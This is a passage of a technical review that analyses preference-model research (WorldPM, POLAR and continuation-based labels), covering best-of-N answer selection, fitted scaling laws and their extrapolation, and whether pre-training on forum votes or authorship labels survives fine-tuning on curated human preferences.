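The team also tested the preference models by using them to choose answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions, wrote 256 answers to each prompt in two public test sets, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. Checkpoints of the 7B and 72B WorldPM models, without fine-tuning on curated preferences, scored the answers, and an AI judge evaluated each checkpoint's highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Because the same language model wrote all the candidates, any difference in the results came from the selection.

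The chosen answers became shorter as training went on, and the 72B model chose shorter ones than the 7B model. The weakening preference for length therefore carried over from forum replies to chatbot answers. The two judges reacted differently to the shorter answers.

| | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge must do | Write its own answer, correct mistakes, then consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise | Choose the best output "from a human perspective", after a concise explanation |
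| 7B against 72B | 72B clearly better, with or without style control | Hard to tell apart until the test controls for length |
| Best training scale | Improves until about 10 million pairs | 72B peaks at 0.6 million pairs |

AlpacaEval's raw results closely followed the length of the chosen answers. The 72B model's results peaked after about 60 of the 1,536 training steps, while the learning rate was still rising.

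Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the instructions. Arena Hard's instructions call for concise answers, which suits WorldPM, while AlpacaEval's leave the judge free to favour long ones. They add that AlpacaEval's judge, unlike Arena Hard's, doesn't reason through its decision, although it is told to give a short explanation first. Arena Hard's instruction to correct mistakes may matter just as much as the one about length, because it makes the benchmark partly a test of correctness, which the 72B model kept getting better at judging.

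The two test sets also use different prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Judging the same chosen answers twice with Arena Hard's instructions, with and without the request for conciseness, would isolate the effect of that request. If the improvement up to 10 million pairs disappeared without the request, the judge had mostly been rewarding brevity.

Both judges are AI models, so neither result directly measures agreement with people. AlpacaEval's judge may favour long answers more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length by estimating which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of language models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. An early peak on the uncorrected test is therefore weak evidence that people would have liked WorldPM's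 later choices less.

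## What do the fitted power laws say, and how far can they be extended?

WorldPM and POLAR both report power laws, but only the POLAR paper gives formulas. Dou and colleagues trained five preference models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens of generated text. They then measured the loss on held-out triples, where the model has to recognise which of two texts shares a source with the reference. With N for the number of parameters, they fitted

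L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425),

and with C for the amount of computation used in training,

L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342).

R², the share of the variation in loss that a formula accounts for, is 0.9886 for the parameter law and 0.9912 for the compute law.

### What the exponents imply

Both exponents are close to zero, so the loss falls slowly.

| | Parameter law | Compute law |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling | Loss falls 2.9% | Loss falls 2.3% |
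| Effect of a tenfold increase | Loss falls 9.3% | Loss falls 7.6% |
| Increase needed to halve the loss | 12 million times | 630 million times |

POLAR-7B took about 160,000 GPU-hours to pre-train. Under the compute law, ten times as much compute, or 1.6 million GPU-hours, would lower the loss by 7.6%. By the same law, halving the loss would take ten million of the same GPUs more than a thousand years.

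These percentages depend only on the exponents. The loss values also depend on the units of N and C, which the paper's text doesn't give. N more likely counts single parameters than millions of parameters, because counting in millions would give the smallest model a loss of 0.76, which is worse than guessing. If N does count single parameters, the parameter law gives a loss of 0.424 at 50 million parameters, 0.373 at 1 billion and 0.343 at 7 billion. For a model that was equally sure about every pair and right as often as it expected to be, those losses would correspond to accuracies of about 85%, 88% and 89%.

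The compute law is harder to interpret because it disagrees with the parameter law. By the usual estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 1-billion-parameter model uses 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations on 54 billion tokens. The compute law then gives a loss of 0.48, while the parameter law gives 0.37 for the same model. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the printed 0.9 could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, which only moves the parameter law's result between 0.35 and 0.39. C would have to be more than 1,300 times larger for the two laws to agree. Either C has an unusual unit or the two fits describe different sets of results.

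The paper's formula for choosing the batch size from the number of parameters and training tokens has a similar problem. Dou and colleagues say that they express both in millions, which would give POLAR-1.8B a batch size of nearly 79,000, but they used 1,940. Counting the tokens in billions gives about 2,000, so the stated unit is probably a mistake. The percentages in the table are therefore safer to use than any predicted loss.

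### WorldPM's curves

Wang and colleagues describe a power-law decline in loss on the adversarial tests and, for larger models, on more of the objective tests. They give no exponent, coefficient or R² for any of these curves. They plot loss against the number of training pairs, which is on a base-2 logarithmic scale, but they don't specify in the captions whether the loss axis is also logarithmic, as a power law requires to appear as a straight line.

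The paper also shifts between two relations. It describes the training loss as decreasing logarithmically, and later says that scaling laws predict linear improvements from exponential growth in data. Under either description, each doubling of the data would lower the loss by a fixed amount, whereas a power law lowers it by a fixed percentage.

The WorldPM runs cover too narrow a range to easily distinguish a power law from a logarithmic decline. The learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 million pairs, which leaves a single tenfold increase, from 1.5 million to 15 million. If the loss fell from 0.50 to 0.40 over that range, then halfway along the logarithmic axis a power law would give 0.447 and a logarithmic decline 0.450. Ordinary test noise could easily hide that difference. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 0.32 and 0.30. After three further tenfold increases,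 the power law would give 0.16 and the logarithmic decline would reach zero.

A good fit to one curve would not provide a general law for WorldPM. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on more votes raised the 7B model's loss but lowered the 72B model's, so the exponent would have opposite signs for the two models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends treating any scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can change between experimental regimes.

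The supply of votes is another limit. Wang and colleagues collected as many StackExchange posts, replies and votes as they could, which gave them 15 million pairs. They suggest that other forums and social media could supply more. But Reddit and Quora votes produced worse models in their trials, so a curve measured on StackExchange may not keep the same slope when the additional votes come from other sites.

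### Testing POLAR's laws on the released models

POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B are larger than any model in the fits, so they could be used to test how well the laws extend. The table gives each law's predicted losses, assuming that N counts single parameters, C counts arithmetic operations, and the largest fitted model was trained on all 54 billion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter law | Compute law |
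|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fitted model, 1B | 54 billion | 54 | 0.373 | 0.477 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 0.94 trillion | 522 | 0.364 | 0.424 |
| POLAR-7B | 3.6 trillion | 514 | 0.343 | 0.387 |

The most useful comparison is between the two released models, because it doesn't depend on the units. POLAR-7B's loss should be 5.6% below POLAR-1.8B's according to the parameter law, and 8.8% below according to the compute law, which also accounts for the additional data.

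Dou and colleagues plot the pre-training loss of both released models and say that it declines steadily and converges stably. They don't compare the final losses with either law in the text. Such a comparison would need care, because the released models differ from the fitted ones in more than size. The released models were trained on about ten times as many tokens per parameter, and they started from language models already trained on 2.5 trillion and 4 trillion tokens. The description of the scaling experiment doesn't specify how the five smaller models started. The difference between training loss and held-out loss should matter less, since each released model went through its data only once.

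The training settings were also extrapolated. The team derived its learning-rate formula from models with 100 million to 924 million parameters, and its batch-size formula from batches of 128 to 1,024. It used batches of 1,940 for POLAR-1.8B and 4,343 for POLAR-7B. Poor settings could make the final losses higher than predicted even if the scaling laws were correct.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) ran a fuller test, training 117 language models on code across many combinations of model size and data size. It then trained three configurations with a large compute budget and compared each measured loss with the predictions of two competing formulas. The POLAR study fitted only one formula for each quantity, using five models, so it can't show whether another formula would better predict the results of larger models.

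### Why a good fit can hide a floor

POLAR's laws have no noise floor, so they can't hold indefinitely if some of its text pairs are too similar to tell apart. The more common form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* defines it, adds a constant for the lowest attainable loss:

L = L∞ + A · X^(−α).

Here only the excess over the floor L∞ follows a power law. Over a short range, the two forms can be almost indistinguishable. The table illustrates this by comparing POLAR's parameter law with an invented curve that has a floor of 0.33 and nearly the same loss at both ends of the fitted range.

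| Parameters | 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) | 0.33 + 9.4 · N^(−0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| 224 million | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| 1 billion | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| 7 billion | 0.343 | 0.356 |
| 100 billion | 0.307 | 0.343 |
| 1 trillion | 0.278 | 0.337 |

Suppose researchers measured five models on the invented curve, with sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 50 million to 1 billion parameters. A pure power law would fit their results with an R² of 0.991, slightly better than the 0.9886 that Dou and colleagues report. But it would predict losses below the floor for models with more than about 16 billion parameters. R² is high because both curves fall smoothly over the fitted range, and it doesn't measure how closely they match beyond that range.

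Five points also leave the exponent uncertain, even if there is no floor. If the parameter law is an ordinary regression on the logarithms of five independent results, an R² of 0.9886 implies a 95% interval of about 0.034 to 0.051 for the exponent's size. Halving the loss could then take from about 800,000 to 670 million times as many parameters. The compute law may use many more points, since the team tracked each model's loss throughout training, but they all come from the same five runs.

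One unusual result can greatly change a fit to only a few points. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a study of models that generate the sprays of particles from collisions, notes that a single dataset size dominates one of its fitted laws. With five evenly spaced models, the smallest and largest together have 80% of the weight in determining the slope.

A study of driving video shows how much the floor can matter in practice. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) trained 72 models of 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and fitted

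L = 0.0596 + 0.1042 · N^(−0.2126),

with N in millions. For a model with 9 billion parameters, this gives a loss of about 0.075, of which the floor makes up four fifths. A pure power law through the formula's values at 135 million and 447 million parameters gives 0.070. The difference looks small, but the pure law underestimates the excess over the floor by nearly a third.

### Could anyone measure POLAR's floor?

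Researchers can sometimes measure a floor directly instead of inferring it from a curve. The jet study, which measured the distance between generated and real jets, also compared real jets with other real jets. This gave a distance of 0.0087, and the study fixed the floor of its fit at that value. Even a perfect generator would be about that far from a finite sample of real data.

A comparable measurement for forum votes would require new, independent votes on the same replies, but the information needed for POLAR already exists. The policies are language models whose weights the researchers had, so they can calculate how likely each policy was to write a given text. An ideal judge would use these probabilities to calculate how likely each candidate was to come from the same policy as the reference. This judge's average loss on a sample of triples would be a lower limit on the loss of any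 preference model, whatever its size.

The result could well be far below 0.33. A passage of several thousand tokens contains many small clues, and each policy's sampling settings rule out some tokens entirely, so one unusual word could identify the source. The source would be harder to identify for short passages or neighbouring checkpoints of one model.

The height of the floor determines whether it matters for planning. If 10% of triples were impossible to tell apart and the rest were perfectly predictable, the floor would be 0.069. The parameter law wouldn't reach that level until about 10²⁶ parameters, so the law could remain a useful approximation for any model developers might build. If half the triples were impossible to tell apart, the floor would be 0.347, and the law's prediction for POLAR-7B would already be slightly below it.

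### Other cheap labels

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built training pairs from the beginnings and endings of web documents. They used 11 million tokens of mathematical text, less than a two-thousandth of WorldPM's data. They report steady gains on two versions of RewardBench, with starting models from several families and of several sizes. This is evidence that labels made without human annotators can help at a small scale, but the gains are benchmark results, and the paper's abstract gives no exponent to compare with POLAR's.

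*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a law to results from preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter preference model. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but each prompt supplied 300 of them, so the number of prompts grew from only 2 to 1,000. A formula that combines a square root and a logarithm fitted well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods.

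That formula describes how much the optimised answers improve according to the same large model that labelled the training data, so the labels and the final test share one standard. Weak labels come from StackExchange voters and records of authorship, while other people judge the results, so the two standards can differ. A law fitted under a single standard can't show how much is lost when they do.

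### From loss to agreement with people

Neither POLAR nor WorldPM provides a law for agreement with human judgement. POLAR's formulas predict only how well a model recognises texts from the same source, and WorldPM's loss on the subjective tests soon stopped falling, so there was no downward trend to fit.

Results from the released POLAR models suggest that pre-training loss can fall without improving agreement with human preferences. Dou and colleagues report that the fine-tuned 1.8B and 7B versions predict human preferences about equally well, although both laws predict a lower pre-training loss for the 7B version. Fine-tuning could have hidden an earlier difference between them, and the paper cannot rule this out because it compares models with and without fine-tuning only at 1.8B.

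Researchers could test the five small models and both released models on the same human comparisons, before any fine-tuning, to see whether agreement with people improves as pre-training loss falls. If agreement levelled off among the small models, a lower loss would be a poor reason to build a larger model. If it kept improving, researchers could fit a curve to agreement itself and use the released models to check the curve's predictions.

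## Does the label have to express a preference?

Nobody had to judge an answer to produce POLAR's authorship labels, whereas forum votes are judgements, though noisy ones. If labels like POLAR's also make a model better at choosing between answers, some of what it learns from forum votes may come from practice at comparing texts rather than from the voters' preferences.

| Training label | Which text wins | Judgement in the label |
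|---|---|---|
| Forum votes, used for WorldPM | The reply with the higher score | Readers' opinions, mixed with other influences on voting |
| Authorship, used for POLAR | The text from the same language model as the reference | None |
| True continuation, used by Fan and colleagues | The passage that really came next in a document | None |

### POLAR before any human rankings

Dou and colleagues tested POLAR-1.8B before fine-tuning. For each prompt, the model received the top-ranked answer as the reference and had to pick the better of the second- and third-ranked answers. It was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

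They also tried a simpler method that needs no policies and picks the answer whose embedding is more similar to the reference's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content, so similar texts get similar lists. With OpenAI's Text-Embedding-3-Large, this method scored 65.5%. The table shows the average and some of the twelve categories, with a conventional preference model for comparison.

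| Category | Embedding similarity | POLAR-1.8B before fine-tuning | POLAR-1.8B after fine-tuning | Skywork-Reward-27B, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66.1 | 65.7 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Chat | 71.1 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.1 | 64.5 | 85.5 | 56.6 |
| STEM | 72.9 | 66.7 | 79.8 | 54.8 |
| Closed and open questions | 57.1 | 70.4 | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| Coding | 47.1 | 59.2 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
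| Reasoning | 77.8 | 92.3 | 69.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of all twelve | 65.5 | 66.3 | 74.0 | 72.4 |

Without fine-tuning, the model was 66.3% accurate. That is clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error with at least 2,000 questions is only about two points. Dou and colleagues still conclude that the model "fails to achieve meaningful performance" in this setting. Their verdict is reasonable as a judgment of what authorship training added, because after 0.94 trillion tokens of it, the model was no more accurate overall than a general-purpose embedding.

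The 92.3% on reasoning probably means very little. All the POLAR and Skywork scores in that category are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests it has only 13 questions. The model would then have got 12 right before fine-tuning and 9 after. A 95% interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to almost 100%. The embedding score of 77.8% doesn't fit 13 questions but would fit 7 out of 9. Dou and colleagues may have tested the embeddings on different questions, so comparisons with that column are only approximate.

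Other categories also have few questions, and the averages give larger categories more weight. The published figures fit best if somewhat more than half of the questions are about harmlessness. With the sizes of the other categories estimated from their percentages, POLAR scores about 67% outside harmlessness before fine-tuning. That is almost level with the 68% for Skywork-Reward-27B, which has fifteen times as many parameters and was trained on curated preferences. But POLAR had a reference to compare with, and the embedding method did nearly as well when given the same reference.

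### Why likeness to the best answer predicts rank

The reference already contains a judgement, because in this test it is the judge's favourite answer. The model therefore receives the judge's first choice before it has to predict the second.

Most of the test comes from the RMB benchmark (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 first listed up to five features that a helpful answer to the prompt should have, then scored each answer from 1 to 5, mainly by how many of these features it had. Suppose the best answer has all five, the second-best has four and the third has three. The second-best then shares four features with the best, and the third shares three. Counting shared features gives the same order as counting good features, so a model can rank the answers correctly without any information about which features are good. This works less well when the best answer is incomplete, because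 another answer gets no credit for a good feature that the best one lacks.

The choice of models also helps. Zhou and colleagues collected answers from 14 language models from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Vicuna 7B. If the best answer came from a strong model, a candidate that reads like a strong model's work is probably the better one. In reinforcement learning, one policy writes all the answers, so this contrast is missing.

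RMB's own reasoning class has 251 prompts, so the category with about 13 questions must come from a different classification. Three human annotators compared a sample of 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench. They agreed with GPT-4's RMB labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. POLAR's accuracy on RMB therefore mainly measures agreement with GPT-4, although Dou and colleagues describe the task as predicting human preferences.

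A text can help a model judge answers even if nobody has ranked the text. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn posts and other user-written texts into questions that the texts would answer. A second model, Prometheus 7B, then scored new answers to those questions, with or without the original text as a reference. With eight scores per answer, the reference raised Prometheus's agreement with GPT-4-Turbo on 202 pairs from 55.2% to 65.6%, counting ties as half. With one score per answer, agreement rose only from 52.5% to 56.9%.

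When Dou and colleagues put references into the prompts of two ordinary preference models, accuracy fell instead, from 66.7% to 64.5% for InternLM2-Reward-20B and from 72.4% to 70.6% for Skywork-Reward-27B. Tan and colleagues chose Prometheus partly because it can score answers against a reference, whereas the two ordinary models were trained to score answers without one. A preference model may therefore need training in comparison before a reference helps. Authorship labels provide that training, but other labels might do so equally well.

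### Clues to a text's author

What a model learns from authorship labels depends on how it tells policies apart. It could use length, formatting, repetition, wording habits or competence.

POLAR's policy pool includes, among others, Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A very small model makes mistakes that a large one would avoid, so a mistake in a text is evidence about which model wrote it. Traces of repetitive loops in the data are also evidence.

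When the reference is a good answer, some of these clues are more useful than others. Good answers are rarely repetitive or incompetent, so a model that matches candidates to the reference on these traits will tend to favour the better one. Matching on length or headings helps only if they affect the judge's verdict. A policy's usual opening phrase may identify it perfectly but be irrelevant to the quality of its answer.

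Recognising a policy doesn't necessarily require subtle clues. Wiliński and colleagues' classifiers separated two models well using only eight features. If many of POLAR's triples are this easy, a model could reach a fairly low pre-training loss without learning the finer distinctions that matter when comparing two good answers.

Researchers could use the existing pool to find out which clues matter. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-72B come from the same developer and probably share many habits, so telling them apart should depend largely on competence. Yi-9B and GLM-4-9B are about the same size but come from different developers, so style should matter more. Comparing POLAR's accuracy on these two kinds of pair would show how much it relies on competence and how much on style. Testing it again with all texts cut to the same length and stripped of formatting would show how much its accuracy depends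 on length and formatting.

### True and false continuations

Fan and colleagues used neither judgements nor policies in what they call a pilot study. They joined mathematical web pages into a long stream of text, cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens, and split each passage into a 512-token prefix and a 1,024-token continuation. The preference model treats the prefix as a prompt and the continuation as an answer. It learns to score the true continuation above the continuations of other passages in the same batch.

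In a batch of 32 passages, each prefix has one true continuation and 31 false ones, which makes 992 comparisons. The training set of 11 million tokens contains about 7,200 passages, or about 220,000 comparisons. The loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty on the squared scores, which discourages extreme values. Without this penalty, best-of-N performance on school maths problems peaked at a small N and eventually became worse than choosing at random.

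The table shows results for four starting models. The last column gives the best RewardBench 2 score that Fan and colleagues list for another preference model of the same size.

| Starting model | RewardBench 1 | RewardBench 2 | Best other model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 | 74.7 |
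| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the RewardBench 2 average by up to 7.7 points. The gain was 16.1 points on maths, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining parts. These figures compare the highest score during training with the untrained model's score, which exaggerates the improvement if the score fluctuates. The untrained score also varies with the random seed. Five untrained versions averaged about 26%, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. The 7.7-point gain is probably real, but the model still scores far below those trained on curated preferences.

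The gain also depends on how the passages are split. It fell from 7.7 points to 0.8 when the researchers split text only at the ends of sentences. They attribute the drop to false continuations being easier to spot. Splitting anywhere often left several passages from the same web page in a batch, while the sentence-based method discarded many passages and mixed unrelated pages. However, splitting mid-sentence also provides a clue, because the true continuation has to complete the broken sentence. The trial changed both the clue and the mix of passages, so it can't show which one caused the drop.

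The data contain judgements even though the labels do not. Fan and colleagues used only the higher-quality portion of two web collections, and the collection with the better text produced the larger gain, 7.7 points compared with 5.3. One of their published training examples is a forum page with a question about Fermat's principle in optics, an answer and readers' comments. On such a page, the true continuation may be a person's answer to the question in the prefix. The two Qwen models had also been instruction-trained, and they scored higher than the Llama models even before learning from continuations.

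A control in the reinforcement-learning experiment suggests further caution. Fan and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with scores from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fitted with a random output layer and given no preference training. This raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 26.8% to 39.9%, and the trained preference model raised it to 42.0%. About 13 of the 15 points therefore came without any preference training on continuations. The trained model also did better than the control in the three other comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.1 points.

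It is unclear why random scores help so much. Each result is the best of five passes through the training problems, which favours any reward that produces fluctuations. The random layer may also happen to reward something useful, such as finishing the answer in the expected form.

Judgement-free labels are much cheaper than human annotation, but they save little compared with an AI judge at the scale of common preference datasets. Fan and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o produce ten such datasets, with about 849,000 pairs in total, would cost about $3,700 for writing the answers and about $2,000 for judging them.

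### The same texts with different labels

RewardBench 1 allows a rough comparison between votes and continuations. Fan and colleagues' 7B Qwen model, trained without votes, scored 73.8%. That is between the scores of the 7B models that Wang and colleagues trained on Quora and Reddit votes, and more than 10 points below the score of the one they trained on StackExchange votes. But Fan and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and trained it on less than a hundredth as much text, mostly about mathematics. Any of these differences could have affected the result as much as the label did.

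Researchers could isolate the label's effect by training copies of one model on the same texts with the same amount of computation, changing only the rule for picking the winner. For StackExchange, they could compare four rules.

| Rule for picking the winner | What the model could learn |
|---|---|
| The reply with more votes wins | What voters reward, including quality and style |
| A coin toss decides | Nothing about which reply is better |
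| The longer reply wins | One surface feature |
| A reply to the question beats a reply to another question | Whether an answer fits its question |

The coin-toss control randomizes the labels to measure the effect of further training on the text alone. It isn't sufficient, because a model trained on random labels does best by giving both replies the same score, so it wouldn't learn anything useful about telling replies apart. Training on votes could therefore give better results than training on random labels even if any other learnable label worked as well as votes.

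Pairing questions with the wrong replies would provide that practice without using votes. If the vote-trained model still did better than a model trained on these pairs, both before and after the same preference fine-tuning, the voters' choices would probably be the reason. But replies to the wrong question are easier to reject than low-scoring replies to the right one. The length rule avoids this problem because it uses the same pairs as the votes.

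A similar experiment for POLAR would keep every triple but choose the candidate that shares more words with the reference. If this worked as well as choosing by authorship, the model would not need to learn about policies.

None of the three papers reports a control of this kind. Dou and colleagues trained a version without the pre-training stage, and Fan and colleagues compared their models with untrained ones, but both comparisons remove the texts and the computation along with the labels. Wang and colleagues compared votes from different forums, where the texts differed too. Fan and colleagues' method would take the least computation to test, since each run needs only 11 million tokens. Researchers could therefore repeat every rule with several random seeds, which they would need to do because the untrained models already differ by several points.

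## Do the gains survive fine-tuning on curated human preferences?

Developers can train a preference model on weak labels first and then fine-tune it on curated preferences, as Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021. The first stage is useful only if the finished model is better than one given the same fine-tuning alone. In WorldPM, training on forum votes first raises the 72B model's accuracy on objective tests by about 5 points with the smallest curated set and by less than 1 point with the largest. POLAR's authorship labels add very little to accuracy after fine-tuning.

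### WorldPM's three curated sets

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B and 72B WorldPM models separately on three sets of comparisons. As a control, they did the same with Qwen2.5 language models of the same sizes that had never trained on votes.

| Curated set | Pairs | Source of the labels | Pairs per update | Updates in two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | Trained human annotators | 128 | About 110 |
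| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | Automatic methods | 512 | About 390 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | Not stated | 512 | About 3,100 |

The WorldPM paper describes all three as human preference datasets, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) lists UltraFeedback among the datasets built with automatic methods. The size of RLHFlow is also uncertain, because the WorldPM paper gives 800,000 pairs but links to a dataset with "80K" in its name.

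HelpSteer2's annotators rated five qualities, but the team used only the helpfulness ratings. UltraFeedback has four answers to each question, which the team split into two separate pairs. Every run made at least two passes through its curated set, and the team kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from that set. Unlike in the 2021 experiments, the final tests came from sources other than the curated sets.

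### How many points the votes add

The paper reports relative improvements, which look larger than the differences in percentage points. On the coding test MBPP-Plus, for example, it reports a rise from 70.50% to 78.76% as an 11.72% improvement, although the difference is 8.26 points. The table gives the differences in points, using the paper's style-controlled results. A positive number means the model pre-trained on votes did better.

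| Tests | 7B, HelpSteer2 | 7B, UltraFeedback | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, HelpSteer2 | 72B, UltraFeedback | 72B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, average of eight | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial, average of three | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
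| Safety, average of four | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The pattern is clearest in the 72B model's objective results, where the gain from pre-training shrinks as the curated set grows. Pre-training removes 17% of the model's errors with HelpSteer2, 12% with UltraFeedback and 4% with RLHFlow. Since the gain shrinks even as a share of the remaining errors, a more accurate model having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the decline.

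The paper's abstract mentions gains of more than 5% on many important subtasks. At 72B, accuracy gains that large come only from the two smaller sets. With RLHFlow, the largest relative gain on any accuracy test is 4.6%, on the maths test MATH.

At 7B, the decline in the objective gain depends on a single test, RewardBench's reasoning part. Pre-training raises accuracy there by 8.4 points with HelpSteer2 but only 0.9 with RLHFlow. Without that test, the average gains barely differ (1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 points). At 72B, the average gain still falls without it, from 5.7 to 3.6 to 0.9 points.

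The gains on human preferences are more surprising, because WorldPM's agreement with Chatbot Arena users had soon stopped improving as it was pre-trained on more votes. After fine-tuning, the models pre-trained on votes agree with those users slightly more often than those without this pre-training in all six comparisons. The models may therefore learn something from forum votes that helps them judge chatbot answers only after curated comparisons have adjusted them to chatbot users' tastes. Every model scores above 96% on the ordinary chat part of RewardBench, so it provides little evidence either way.

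The paper reports only one run for each combination. That matters little for a gain of 5 points across eight tests, but it makes the 72B result with RLHFlow uncertain. Scores improved on seven of the eight objective tests in that comparison, but all eight were run on the same two trained models, so one lucky training run could have raised most of them.

### Size, quality or something else?

The three curated sets differ in prompts, answers and labellers as well as size, so the table can't show that pre-training is less useful because the set is larger. The average accuracy on the eight objective tests helps show how much the choice of set matters.

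| Curated set | 7B without votes | 7B with votes | 72B without votes | 72B with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| RLHFlow | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

At both model sizes, training on votes and then on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs gives better results than training on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs alone. This is the strongest argument for preference pre-training for a developer who can afford only a few thousand human comparisons. But RLHFlow alone does better than votes followed by either smaller set. A 7B model trained only on RLHFlow beats a 72B model trained only on HelpSteer2 by 2.7 points. A developer with access to a set like RLHFlow would therefore gain more from using it than from pre-training on 15 million votes.

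Some of RLHFlow's advantage may come from its subject matter. On RM-Bench's maths part, the 72B model scores 87.8% after training on RLHFlow alone and about 73% with either of the other sets alone. A set with many maths comparisons could produce this advantage whatever its size. The maths part is also the only objective test where votes reduced the 72B model's accuracy, by 1.6 points.

The ranking also depends on the benchmark. If we average RewardBench's four parts instead, the best 72B model is the one trained on votes and then HelpSteer2, with 94.5%, compared with 93.1% for RLHFlow alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 public preference models and found that a rise in RewardBench scores from about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably bring better results elsewhere, so this reversal probably deserves less weight than the objective tests.

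Researchers could isolate the effect of dataset size by fine-tuning on random samples of 7,000 and 100,000 pairs from RLHFlow and on the full set, so that each model sees the same kind of data. With three repeats, and with and without earlier training on votes, this would take 18 fine-tuning runs at each model size.

Another possible explanation is that the control models had too little training. Without preference pre-training, they start fine-tuning with a new output layer and get only about 110 updates in two passes through HelpSteer2, while WorldPM has already had 1,536 updates on a similar task. Some of WorldPM's advantage could come from having learned to compare answers at all, which it might have learned equally well from other labels. The 7B model's large gain on the reasoning part of RewardBench after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 would fit this explanation.

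Longer fine-tuning might not help the control models, because they could start to memorise such a small dataset. A better control would be a model trained to pick the longer of the same forum replies before fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, since this would teach it to compare answers without using the votes.

### What fine-tuning undoes

Before fine-tuning on curated preferences, WorldPM is about 90% accurate on the chat part of RM-Bench. After fine-tuning, the 72B model's accuracy is 82.2% with HelpSteer2, 79.5% with UltraFeedback and 84.5% with RLHFlow. These results are close to those of the models that never trained on votes, so fine-tuning removes most of the gain from the votes on this test.

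Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features, moving the model's accuracy towards what the curated set alone would produce. Accuracy fell much less on OffsetBias, another adversarial test, where the 72B model still scores between 87.5% and 89.8%. Training on votes adds 6.6 points there when the curated set is HelpSteer2.

RM-Bench chat has 129 questions, so each is worth 0.8 points and small differences in score mean little. At 72B, the models with and without vote training differ by no more than one or two questions, whichever curated set is used. The drop from about 90% is larger, at 7 to 14 questions. Mixing some forum pairs into the fine-tuning data might prevent this drop, which would be easy to test.

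Style control also makes the gains from votes look smaller on the adversarial tests, because it uses each test's own labels to correct for length and formatting. On RM-Bench chat, it raises the 7B model fine-tuned only on HelpSteer2 from 51.9%, barely better than guessing, to 78.3%. A preference model in ordinary use gets no such correction. The table compares the average gains from votes on the three adversarial tests with and without style control.

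| Curated set | 7B, style-controlled | 7B, uncorrected | 72B, style-controlled | 72B, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.4 | 6.8 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| RLHFlow | 1.3 | 6.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Training on votes makes the 7B model less likely to choose long or heavily formatted wrong answers, and much of that improvement survives fine-tuning. This should matter in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on uncorrected scores. At 72B, the gain is substantial only with HelpSteer2. The correction hardly changes the 72B model's objective gains, which are 5.1, 3.4 and 1.0 points without it.

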